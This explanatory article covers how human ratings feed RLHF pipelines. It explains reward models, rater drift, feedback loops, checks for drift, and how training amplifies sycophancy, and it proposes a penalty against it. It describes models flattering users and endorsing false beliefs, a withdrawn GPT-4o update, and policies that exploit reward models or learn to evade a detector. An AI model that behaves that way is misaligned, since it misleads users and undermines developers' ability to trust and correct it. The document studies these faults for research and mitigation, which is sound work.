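# Human feedback in automated machine learning pipelines: drift, bias and degradation

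## How models are trained and retrained with human feedback

In machine learning, engineers use examples to adjust the numbers inside a model until its outputs come close to what they want, rather than writing out the rules for a task. For much of what people now ask of AI systems, however, no formula can identify a good output, such as a helpful answer or a tactful reply. Developers therefore show people a model's outputs, record their judgments, and use many thousands of these judgments to guide training.

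A rater is a person who judges a model's responses. Paid raters compare responses by following written instructions. Users of a product also rate responses, for instance by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The best-known method for improving a model with these ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

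Companies rarely train a model of this kind only once. They collect data, train the model, test it, release it, monitor it and retrain it. Engineers call this largely automated series of steps a pipeline. People's reactions to one version can become training data for the next.

### Fine-tuning and reward signals

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the stages of the pipeline behind ChatGPT. The company published it after withdrawing an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users. GPT-4o had received five major updates in about a year. Each involved new post-training, which follows a much larger first training run in which the model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Engineers often test many small adjustments separately and then merge them into one candidate model.

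Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good responses from people or existing models. Without this step, a model tends to continue the text it is given instead of answering it. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a raw model given the question "What is the capital of France?" continues with the same question about Germany and Italy.

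Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training program makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. At OpenAI, the signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the result. Staff choose the signals and their weights, and the company says this choice shapes how the finished model behaves.

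Lambert traces the classic recipe for training with human feedback to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, and puts its size at roughly 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for learning what raters prefer and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. By 2026, the leading models go through many rounds of training, and a growing share of it uses rewards that a program can check, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem. Human judgment is still used where no such check exists. Language models now supply some of that judgment in place of human raters, but outsiders do not know how much they supply for the latest models.

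### From ratings to a reward model

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every response the model writes in training, and there are far more responses than people could read. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, on a limited set of human ratings to predict how people would score a response. To produce these ratings, people usually compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, which is much easier than writing a good response.

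Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance that a rater prefers one response to another depend on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

When the reward model gives two outputs equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring output has a 73 percent chance if the gap is 1 and an 88 percent chance if the gap is 2. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

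The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing, and a score of 4 has no meaning by itself. Both responses in a comparison may be wrong, since the winner only has to be preferred to the other. Some developers ask raters how strongly they prefer one response, on an eight-step scale, but still reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. Because each response has a single score, the formula can't represent two groups of raters wanting different things, and treats their disagreement as noise.

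### From the reward model to the policy

In reinforcement learning the model under training goes by the name of policy, because it amounts to a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The obvious aim would be a policy with the highest possible reward. But the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy that chases its scores without limit will find responses that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood after fine-tuning. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective as

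$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

In words: find the policy $\pi$ with the highest average reward, minus a charge for its distance from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The distance is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability of the responses that the new policy writes. Its unit is the nat, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The number β sets the optimisation pressure. A large β makes the charge small and lets the policy go further in pursuit of reward. (Many other texts attach the same letter to the penalty, which reverses its meaning.)

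In theory, the objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. For example, if the reference policy gives each of two answers half the time and the reward model scores one of them a point higher, the new policy with β at 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 73 percent of the time, at a distance of 0.11 nats from the reference policy. With β at 5, it gives that answer more than 99 percent of the time, at a distance of 0.65 nats. The reward model predicts that a rater would still prefer the other answer in about one comparison out of four, but at that setting users would almost never see it.

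Most RLHF still used a KL penalty in 2026, according to Lambert. The penalty discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model but does not change the reward model. *Controllable AI* (2026) points out that when a reward is out of date or a policy has learned to exploit it, the penalty limits the damage without repairing the reward.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) explain in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that the reward model is trained on responses from the fine-tuned policy. Optimising the policy against the reward model then changes the policy, so the reward model has to score kinds of response that were absent from its training data. The usual solution is iterated RLHF. In each round, the latest policy generates new pairs of responses, raters compare them, developers train a new reward model, and the policy is trained against it.

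In each round, developers can keep all the old comparisons or only the newest batch, and they can start the policy from its latest version or go back to the fine-tuned one. Continuing from the latest version saves work, but Wolf and colleagues note that later training may fail to remove bad behaviour from an earlier round.

### Testing, release and monitoring

Before deciding whether to release a model, OpenAI checks it in several ways. Staff run offline evaluations on stored sets of test questions in mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experts on the staff also talk with the model in sessions the company calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations focus mostly on the harm a malicious user could do, and a bad result can block a launch. Finally, in an A/B test, the company gives the new model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, their choices between side-by-side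 responses, and their product usage. After a release, staff monitor early usage and feedback, and can restore the previous version.

User ratings can enter the cycle twice, as a reward signal in training and as a measure of success in the A/B test. If users tend to reward a fault, training can reinforce it and the A/B test can then count it as a success.

Paid raters work more slowly than the software around them. In the contracts that Lambert describes, the developer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions, and ratings then arrive in weekly batches, over about six weeks for a contract of about $500,000. The early batches serve partly to settle what the developer wants, and more of their ratings are discarded than in later batches. Vendors book their workforce weeks ahead, so a developer can't easily postpone collection until the next model is ready. Yet ratings are most useful when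 they cover on-policy data, which in this industry means responses from the current model or a closely related one.

Other parts of the cycle can run with nobody present. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide for engineers last reviewed in 2024, describes the automation step by step. It deals mainly with predictive systems such as product recommenders, where retraining is more routine than for chat models. At the lowest level, people carry out every step by hand and release a new version perhaps twice a year. At higher levels the pipeline retrains the model by itself, and any of these events can set it off:

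- a person starts it by hand;
- a schedule comes due, whether daily, weekly or monthly;
- new training data arrive;
- a monitor detects that the model's performance has dropped;
- a monitor detects that the incoming data have changed markedly.

The pipeline runs automatic checks before and after training. If the data arrive in an unexpected format, the pipeline stops and waits for a person. If the format is right but the statistics have shifted, it retrains the model. It then compares the new model with the one in service and promotes the new one only if it performs better. Even at the highest level of automation, Google Cloud leaves the analysis of the data and the model to people. This human analysis matters because a monitor can detect a shift in the statistics but cannot distinguish a change in the world from a change in people's behavior caused by the last release.

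### Four changes that share the name drift

Engineers call almost any such change over time "drift". The word covers at least four different events, and they need different remedies.

The inputs to a model may change. OpenAI found that people were asking ChatGPT deeply personal questions much more often than a year earlier. What made a good reply to any one of those questions may have stayed the same, but the mix of questions had shifted towards a kind of conversation that had not been one of the company's main concerns.

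The correct output for a given input can change over time. For example, a fashion recommender has to follow trends, so it should show a customer with unchanged habits different coats this winter from last. Specialists usually call this "concept drift", but terminology is loose, and Google Cloud uses the term for a change in the inputs.

Rater drift is any change over time in how the same raters, or the pool as a whole, judge the same material. Someone who compares responses for hours may judge the last pair by a different standard from the first, but Lambert points out that reward modelling treats each judgment as independent. The pool can also change as people join and leave.

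Lastly, the reward signal may move away from what its designers want, even if every rater's standards stay the same. OpenAI believes that adding a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o's training helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. According to *Controllable AI*, the gap between the measured reward and the intended one moves in whatever direction lowers the training loss fastest, and nothing in the objective corrects it.

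Retraining on fresh data makes sense when the inputs or the right answers have changed. It does not help with rater drift, because the new ratings contain the same drift, and more training against a faulty reward moves the policy further in the wrong direction. These cases can look alike in the data a pipeline collects. If this month's raters favour shorter answers, shorter answers may have become more useful, or the raters may be tired.

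### Direct and hidden feedback loops

A feedback loop exists where a model's outputs affect the data used to train it or its successor. Engineers knew about this problem long before chat assistants. In the 2015 paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google applied the idea of technical debt, the extra long-term work that programmers create by building quickly, to machine learning. They observed that learning systems mix their input signals so thoroughly that nobody can improve one in isolation, and called this principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The extra thumbs signal at OpenAI is a later example.

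In a direct loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data. A shop's recommender that learns from clicks gets none on products it never displays, so it collects no evidence of whether customers would like them. In theory the right tool is a bandit algorithm, which deliberately tries uncertain options to learn about them, but Sculley and colleagues warn that such algorithms may not scale to the number of options in real products. They suggest adding some randomness to what the system shows, or keeping part of the data free from the model's influence.

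Iterated RLHF contains a direct feedback loop by design. The policy writes both of the responses that raters compare, so raters cannot choose an answer the policy does not produce. Developers accept this because the reward model must be trained on the kind of responses it will score. The loop does harm only when it already contains a flaw, such as a habit among raters that carries over from each round to the next.

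In a hidden loop, two systems affect each other indirectly through the outside world, even if neither takes the other's output as data. Sculley and colleagues describe a web page on which one system picks the products and another picks the reviews. Improving one system changes how users click on the other's selections, and the other system then learns from those clicks. The systems may also belong to different owners. If two investment firms each run a model that predicts share prices, a bug in one model can change how the other bids and buys.

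Both kinds of loop make it hard to predict a model's behavior before release. They are even harder to detect when they act gradually, as they may when a model is updated infrequently. Researchers can study direct loops statistically using their own records. The two investment firms cannot study the loop between them this way, because each has records of only one side.

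## Why human ratings change over time

Developers who retrain a model on new ratings assume that raters are applying the same standard as they did months earlier. When rater drift changes that standard, the reward model learns the new one, sometimes without anyone having chosen it.

Direct evidence is scarce because the most widely used preference datasets rarely include two ratings of the same response by the same person. Much of what researchers know comes from smaller datasets, psychology experiments and surveys on crowdwork platforms, where people do short online tasks for pay.

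### Preferences formed on the spot

People can rate a response without having had an opinion about it beforehand. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Psychologists later showed that people often form a preference while answering, from whatever the wording or setting brings to mind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to RLHF in *Position*.

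Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in AI training data using PRISM, a public dataset in which people score models' replies on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases where one person had scored the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. They sorted the cases into four types.

| Type of response | What lies behind the rating | Cases | One rater's scores for the same reply |
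|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task requires it | 25 | A routine reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot, which depends on what the rater has in mind | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | A fault in the task, or a misreading of it | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 |
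| Genuine preference | A real value, in this case an unsettled one | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

The researchers sorted the cases by their own judgment, considering the content, the quality of the reply, the pattern of scores, whether reasonable criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it. They labelled all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, but this nearly follows from the method, since generic content was one of the grounds for that label. Because they picked only cases with large gaps, the 44 cases cannot show how often raters contradict themselves.

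Ratings also depend on how a prompt is worded. In PluriHarms, a second dataset, 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, scores differed by more than 30 points in about one in six comparisons.

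Ghafouri and colleagues then asked what happens to the final labels if a developer removes inconsistent raters. They measured inconsistency differently from the PRISM comparison. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how widely each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected from the same number of that rater's scores picked at random. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores are as scattered within a theme as across the whole dataset.

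Next they simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters and labelling each prompt harmful or not by majority vote, with a cut-off at 50. They compared panels drawn from the whole pool with panels drawn from its more consistent half. They report that removing the inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6 percent of prompts. In their appendix they give counts instead, with 17 prompts changing label when only the consistent raters are used and 11 when only the inconsistent ones are.

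The result shows that labels depend heavily on who sits on a small panel, but not that the consistent raters are right. A theme can contain both mild and severe prompts, so a rater who carefully tells them apart will get a high ratio and look inconsistent, while one who scores everything at 90 will look consistent. The consistent half did give harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. They also found that age, education, politics and personality hardly predicted inconsistency, so a developer can't use these traits to screen raters when hiring.

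If many raters have no settled preference, small changes in their surroundings can change the ratings of a whole pool. For example, a redesigned rating page that emphasizes length or politeness might shift thousands of ratings from one day to the next.

### Fatigue and stress

Raters guess more when they are tired. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater as someone who judges some pairs carefully and guesses at random on the rest. Such guessing weakens the recorded preference but doesn't reverse it. For example, if careful raters prefer one response 80 percent of the time, and tiredness makes them guess on a fifth of the pairs, the recorded preference falls to 74 percent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5).

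Stress would do more damage if it pushed many raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that it might. On their account, raters under sustained strain come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort, validate the user unconditionally and delay practical advice.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with a plan for an audit, and say they have no direct evidence of such a change in preference raters. Strain is documented mainly among content moderators and safety labellers, who handle large volumes of violent or abusive material with little support. Some of them may also rate preferences for the same vendors, but public records do not show how many.

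If a fraction $f$ of ratings comes from people under strain, and strain changes the probability of a choice by $\delta$, the average over all ratings moves by $f\delta$. For example, if strain affects 20 percent of ratings and shifts the probability by 15 percentage points, the average moves by 3 percentage points. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions does not reduce this shift.

Shared conditions also make a large pool of raters less informative than it looks. When raters are in groups of $n$ and their judgments have a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, the effective number of independent raters is the total divided by $1+(n-1)\rho$. A thousand raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1, carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters.

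Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that the more distressing material raters have seen, the more they will like unconditional validation. This is the most direct of their five predictions, but testing it requires records that only companies and vendors hold. The other four concern models' outputs, including one that the comforting style should be strongest in replies about trauma or loneliness and weakest in replies to factual questions.

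A planned pilot would give 200 prompts to three versions of Tulu 3, an open model, to test whether this style can be measured reliably. It could not show whether the style comes from the raters. The hypothesis would be weaker if preference data showed that raters' choices stayed stable over time, after controlling for changes in topic, model version and guidelines.

### New guidelines and new raters

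Developers sometimes change the rating standard deliberately, for example by revising the instructions after seeing the early ratings. Even small edits can change what a rating measures. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of asking whether a response is "accurate" versus "accurate and complete". A correct but partial answer meets only the first standard. If a developer pools ratings from before and after such an edit, the reward model treats the difference in standards as ordinary disagreement between raters.

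The standard raters apply can also change while the written instructions stay the same. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each can apply their own reading consistently, so checking only whether raters contradict themselves will not reveal the difference. If raters with one reading replace raters with another, the meaning of the ratings changes.

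Turnover can move the average without anyone changing their mind. Suppose each rater in a pool picks the longer answer half the time. If half of them are replaced by raters who pick it 70 percent of the time, the pool's average rises to 60 percent. Removing raters for quality control can also shift the average, whether or not the developer intends it. In PluriHarms, dismissing the inconsistent raters would have made the pool stricter about harm.

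### Raters who use AI to do the work

Some crowdworkers hand the task to a chatbot. In an early measurement in July 2023, reported in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) asked 168 workers on Prolific to summarise medical abstracts. Using a classifier trained on older human summaries and AI-written ones, they estimated that about a third of the answers were AI-written. In a second experiment with 720 workers, they asked some not to use AI and showed them the text as an image they couldn't copy, which reduced the estimated share from 28 to 16 percent. The AI-written summaries kept more of the key terms but resembled one another more closely.

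Recent figures for suspected AI use among online workers vary widely between platforms. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in outside text, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8 percent of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7 percent of 49 on Mechanical Turk. If a vendor switched from one platform to the other, a developer could receive very different data under the same instructions.

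The lower figure for Prolific does not prove that its workers have stopped using AI since 2023. Summarising a medical abstract is more tempting to hand over to AI than answering a short opinion survey, and the two teams used different detection methods. Neither team could check how many workers had actually used AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, which ran until March 2026, of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Of these, 44 had noticed AI-written answers. The share was 60 percent among those with more than five years' experience, so some of the less experienced researchers may have missed them.

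All of these figures concern written answers, while a preference rating is usually a click. It is not known how often raters for AI companies let a chatbot choose for them. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI users answered six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions differently from everyone else, but many of these people probably used AI for the writing and clicked through the rest carelessly. Only 67 percent of them passed an easy comprehension question, against 91 percent of the others, and the chatbots the researchers tried all got it right.

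Raters' use of AI can cause drift. The share of raters who rely on a chatbot may grow, or the chatbot's maker may update it, which can change all of those raters' ratings at once.

### Raters whose judgment shifts through exposure to AI

Even people who do the work themselves can pick up a bias from AI output. The clearest evidence comes from experiments by Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Half of the arrays were sad, but people chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time, and an image-recognition model trained on their answers chose it 65 percent of the time.

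A new group of 50 then did the task alone and chose "more sad" in 49.9 percent of cases. Next, they gave their own answer to each array, saw the model's answer, and could change theirs. The share of "more sad" among their first answers rose to 56.3 percent on average and to 61.4 percent in the last block. They gave these answers before seeing the model's answer for that array, so they had learned its bias rather than just copied it. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such rise.

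Part of the effect came from whether the answers were labelled as human or AI. When the researchers falsely labelled the model's answers as another person's, participants chose "more sad" only 55.3 percent of the time in the last block. When the researchers falsely labelled human answers as AI, the figure still rose to 54.6 percent.

People were poor judges of this influence. In another task, they estimated the share of moving dots that went right, with help from an accurate, a biased or a noisy algorithm. The biased algorithm distorted their estimates as much as the accurate one improved them, yet they reported that the accurate one had influenced them more. Asking raters whether AI has affected their judgment is therefore unlikely to show whether it has.

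A third experiment comes closer to what preference raters do, because participants looked at AI output rather than AI verdicts. Glickman and Sharot showed them pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 percent of which showed white men. Participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32 percent of trials before seeing the pictures and in 38 percent afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no significant change.

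Preference raters read model output for hours at a time, so they could plausibly come to expect its length, tone or formatting. However, nobody in these experiments rated chatbot replies, and Glickman and Sharot did not test whether the effects last. They also found that an accurate AI makes people's judgments more accurate, so exposure to AI can also improve ratings.

### Why agreement can hide shared drift

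Developers often judge the quality of ratings by how well raters agree with each other. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who choose at random will agree on about half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them picks each option. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

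Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs of answers, each with a longer and a shorter answer. At first, each rater picks the longer answer 50 times, and they agree on 80 pairs. When they judge the same pairs again some months later, each picks the longer answer 70 times, and they agree on 84 pairs.

| | First round | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer picked by each rater | 50 | 70 |
| Both pick the longer answer | 40 | 62 |
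| Both pick the shorter answer | 40 | 22 |
| They disagree | 20 | 16 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.62 |

In the later round, chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.62. Both measures of agreement have risen, although both raters have drifted by 20 points towards longer answers. Kappa compares the raters only with each other, not with their own earlier judgments, so a developer who watched only kappa would conclude that the ratings had improved slightly.

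Testing the reward model on ratings held back from training can also miss drift. If those ratings come from the same pool of raters in the same months, they contain the same drift, and a reward model that has learned it will score well.

### Checks for rater drift and their limits

The 20-point drift is visible in the example only because the raters judged the same pairs twice. Normally, each new model writes new responses, so the responses and the raters' standards can change at the same time. Anchor items are a fixed set of examples, mixed in with raters' ordinary work, that they judge again at intervals. Since these responses stay the same, a change in their ratings must come from the raters, the instructions or the outside world.

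Anchor sets have to be large enough to detect slow drift. With 100 independent judgments at each date, a change of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be chance. Detecting a 5-point change takes roughly 770 judgments at each date. Anchor sets also become less useful over time, because raters may come to recognise the items, facts go out of date, and an old set contains none of the new kinds of response from the latest model. A change in anchor ratings also doesn't show whether the old or new standard is right, since raters may have learned to spot errors they used to miss.

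Showing a rater the same pair twice tests whether that person chooses consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. By their estimate, repeating 5 percent adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. The usual alternative is to have an expert check a sample of ratings, but preferences have no true answer to check against. Liu and colleagues calculate that on three of four datasets, even under ideal conditions, an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 ratings per rater to tell careful work from careless work.

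Repeated pairs do better in Liu and colleagues' analysis, but 20 are still too few to reliably tell a careful rater from a somewhat less careful one. If raters repeat their choice 95 percent of the time when they are careful, the formula implies that someone who is careful on 95 percent of pairs will repeat about 19 choices out of 20, and someone who is careful on only 80 percent will repeat about 17. Repeats can also miss drift when the gap between ratings is short. A rater whose standards shifted in January and have not changed since will look consistent in March, unless some of the repeated pairs were first rated before January.

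When the pool of raters changes, old and new raters should overlap and judge the same pairs under the same instructions. The developer can then compare how often the two groups agree and how often each picks longer, more cautious or more flattering answers. If the groups differ only on certain kinds of item, they often interpret a word like "helpful" differently, which interviews with a few raters can confirm. The overlap doubles the cost of rating the shared items. It also makes the old raters the reference, so if their judgments have drifted, training new raters to match them passes on the drift.

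Dated guidelines make it possible to trace a jump in the ratings to its cause. Each rating should be stored with the version of the instructions, the date and a code for the rater. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for sudden changes around new guidelines, new model versions and changes in vendor policy. These often happen at the same time, and then the dates alone aren't enough to separate their effects. Having some raters judge the anchor items under both versions of the guidelines can isolate the effect of the new guidelines.

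Detecting AI-written ratings is the least reliable of these checks. Records of copying and pasting catch the simplest cases but miss people who photograph the screen or retype the answer. Blocking pasting can backfire. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5 percent of participants still used AI, while 29 percent gave one-word or irrelevant answers. Software that looks for AI-like prose can't help when the rating is a click, because there is no text to analyze.

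For that case, *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical test. The developer has a chatbot answer the same questions, then groups the questions by the chatbot's answer. Within each group, a worker gains a point for matching a colleague on the same question and loses one for matching that colleague's answer to a different question. Someone who copies the chatbot gives the same answer throughout the group, so the gains and losses cancel out. People who judge for themselves match their colleagues more often on the same question than on different ones, so their scores are positive.

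The test works only if the developer's chatbot answers much like the ones the workers use, and it may miss workers who combine their own judgment with a chatbot's. Raters earn points for matching their colleagues, so those who have all drifted in the same direction can still score well.

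## How training enlarges the biases and errors of raters

A small, steady bias in the ratings can make a model worse with every round of training, even if its raters' standards never change. The best-studied case is sycophancy, in which a model endorses a user's false beliefs. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update because of this fault. Even if raters only slightly prefer sycophantic answers to corrections, training can produce a model that agrees with users most of the time.

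### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Shapira and colleagues proved how far optimisation shifts any habit in a policy's responses. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 when a response shows the habit and 0 when it does not. Because the ideal policy reweights responses by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$, the frequency of the habit changes by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(g(x,y),\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\big]}$$

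Both the covariance and the average are taken over the reference policy's responses. The covariance is positive when responses with the habit have higher values of $e^{\beta r}$ on average than the rest. If agreeable answers tend to score well for any reason, training makes them more common, even if the reward model has no rule about agreement.

Under weak optimisation pressure, training makes a model more likely to endorse a false belief if answers that endorse it receive a higher average reward than answers that correct it.

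Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief 20 percent of the time and otherwise corrects it, and raters prefer the endorsing answer 55 percent of the time. If all answers of the same kind get the same reward, the Bradley-Terry formula gives endorsing answers a reward advantage of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Training multiplies the odds of endorsement by $e^{0.20\beta}$, where a larger β means stronger optimization for the reward. The model then endorses the belief 23 percent of the time at β = 1, about 41 percent at β = 5, and about 65 percent at β = 10.

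A 55 percent preference is easy to miss, because a developer would need about 400 comparisons between endorsing and correcting answers to distinguish it clearly from an even split.

Retraining has the same effect as more pressure when each round starts from the last model. Two such rounds at β = 5 also bring the rate to 65 percent, although the raters preferred endorsement 55 percent of the time throughout. The policy moves only 0.11 nats from its predecessor in the first round and 0.12 in the second, but it ends up 0.48 nats from the original model. If the developer instead starts each round from the original model, with the same gap and the same β, the rate stays at 41 percent.

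### Why a confident model changes little

For a habit that is either present or absent, the covariance contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the habit's frequency under the reference policy. The factor is 0.25 when the model endorses a belief half the time, but about 0.01 when it does so 1 percent of the time. If a model almost always gives the right answer whatever the user believes, there are few endorsing answers to reward. The table shows the same reward gap of 0.20 at different starting values of $p$.

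| Endorsement before training | After β = 1 | After β = 5 | After β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 20% | 23% | 41% | 65% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 7% |

This protection weakens if the developer starts each round of training from the latest model. Each round at β = 5 multiplies the odds by 2.7, so a model that starts at 1 percent reaches 60 percent after five rounds.

A developer cannot predict whether training will increase agreement just from how often agreement wins comparisons. Suppose that nine in ten endorsing answers beat a correction 60 percent of the time, while the tenth is crude flattery and wins only 1 percent of the time. Endorsing answers then win 54 percent of all comparisons, yet their average reward is lower than that of corrections because the crude flattery scores so badly. Very weak training pressure slightly reduces endorsement. At β = 1, however, endorsement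 rises from 20 to 25 percent, because training almost eliminates the crude flattery and makes the subtler kind more common. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur, so a developer has to look at the spread of the scores as well as their average.

### Tests on open reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how common these reward gaps are in three open reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The prompts used trivia and mathematics questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and AQuA. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. The reward models gave the supportive answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, and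 the largest model did no better than the smallest.

The researchers then checked whether the gap predicts behaviour, using best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from a model and returns the one with the highest reward. A larger N therefore selects more strongly for reward. As N grew, the model endorsed the user's error more often on prompts where supportive answers scored higher, and less often on the other prompts.

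Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, so even a tiny gap can have a large effect. In the example with a 20 percent starting rate, the best of 4 answers endorses the false belief 59 percent of the time, and the best of 16 does so 97 percent of the time.

The figure of 30 to 40 percent probably includes some preference for style, because the two sets of instructions produced different tones and a reward model may score an encouraging tone higher whatever the content. A few prompts also contain no false belief to correct. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. Accurate answers scored higher on most prompts, and optimisation on those prompts should reduce sycophancy.

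### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing endorsement on a given prompt is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the reference policy's endorsing answers and $m_0$ the average over its correcting ones. In the worked example λ equals the reward gap of 0.20, and the model goes on endorsing the belief 20 percent of the time. Among all policies that endorse the belief no more often than the reference policy does, this one is closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would have produced. It therefore gives up as little as possible of what the model gains from the rest of its training.

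To apply the penalty, a developer must know which beliefs are false and have software that detects when an answer endorses one, even by implication. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to endorse false beliefs in ways the detector misses. The researchers suggest a single average penalty as a less demanding substitute for one per prompt, but they have not tested either in a full training run. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman used a similar penalty to reduce sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

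The penalty also holds the habit only at its level in the reference policy. If an earlier round raised endorsement to 41 percent and the next round starts from that model, the penalty keeps endorsement at 41 percent.

### How much raters favour agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Anthropic, provides the classic evidence that raters favour agreement. It analysed 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 labelled how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether they matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen when the other features were equal. The largest effects were about 6 percentage points, so the 55 percent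 in the worked example is realistic. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though truthful replies also had an advantage.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote replies to users who stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a correction with no explanation 95 percent of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also mostly chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

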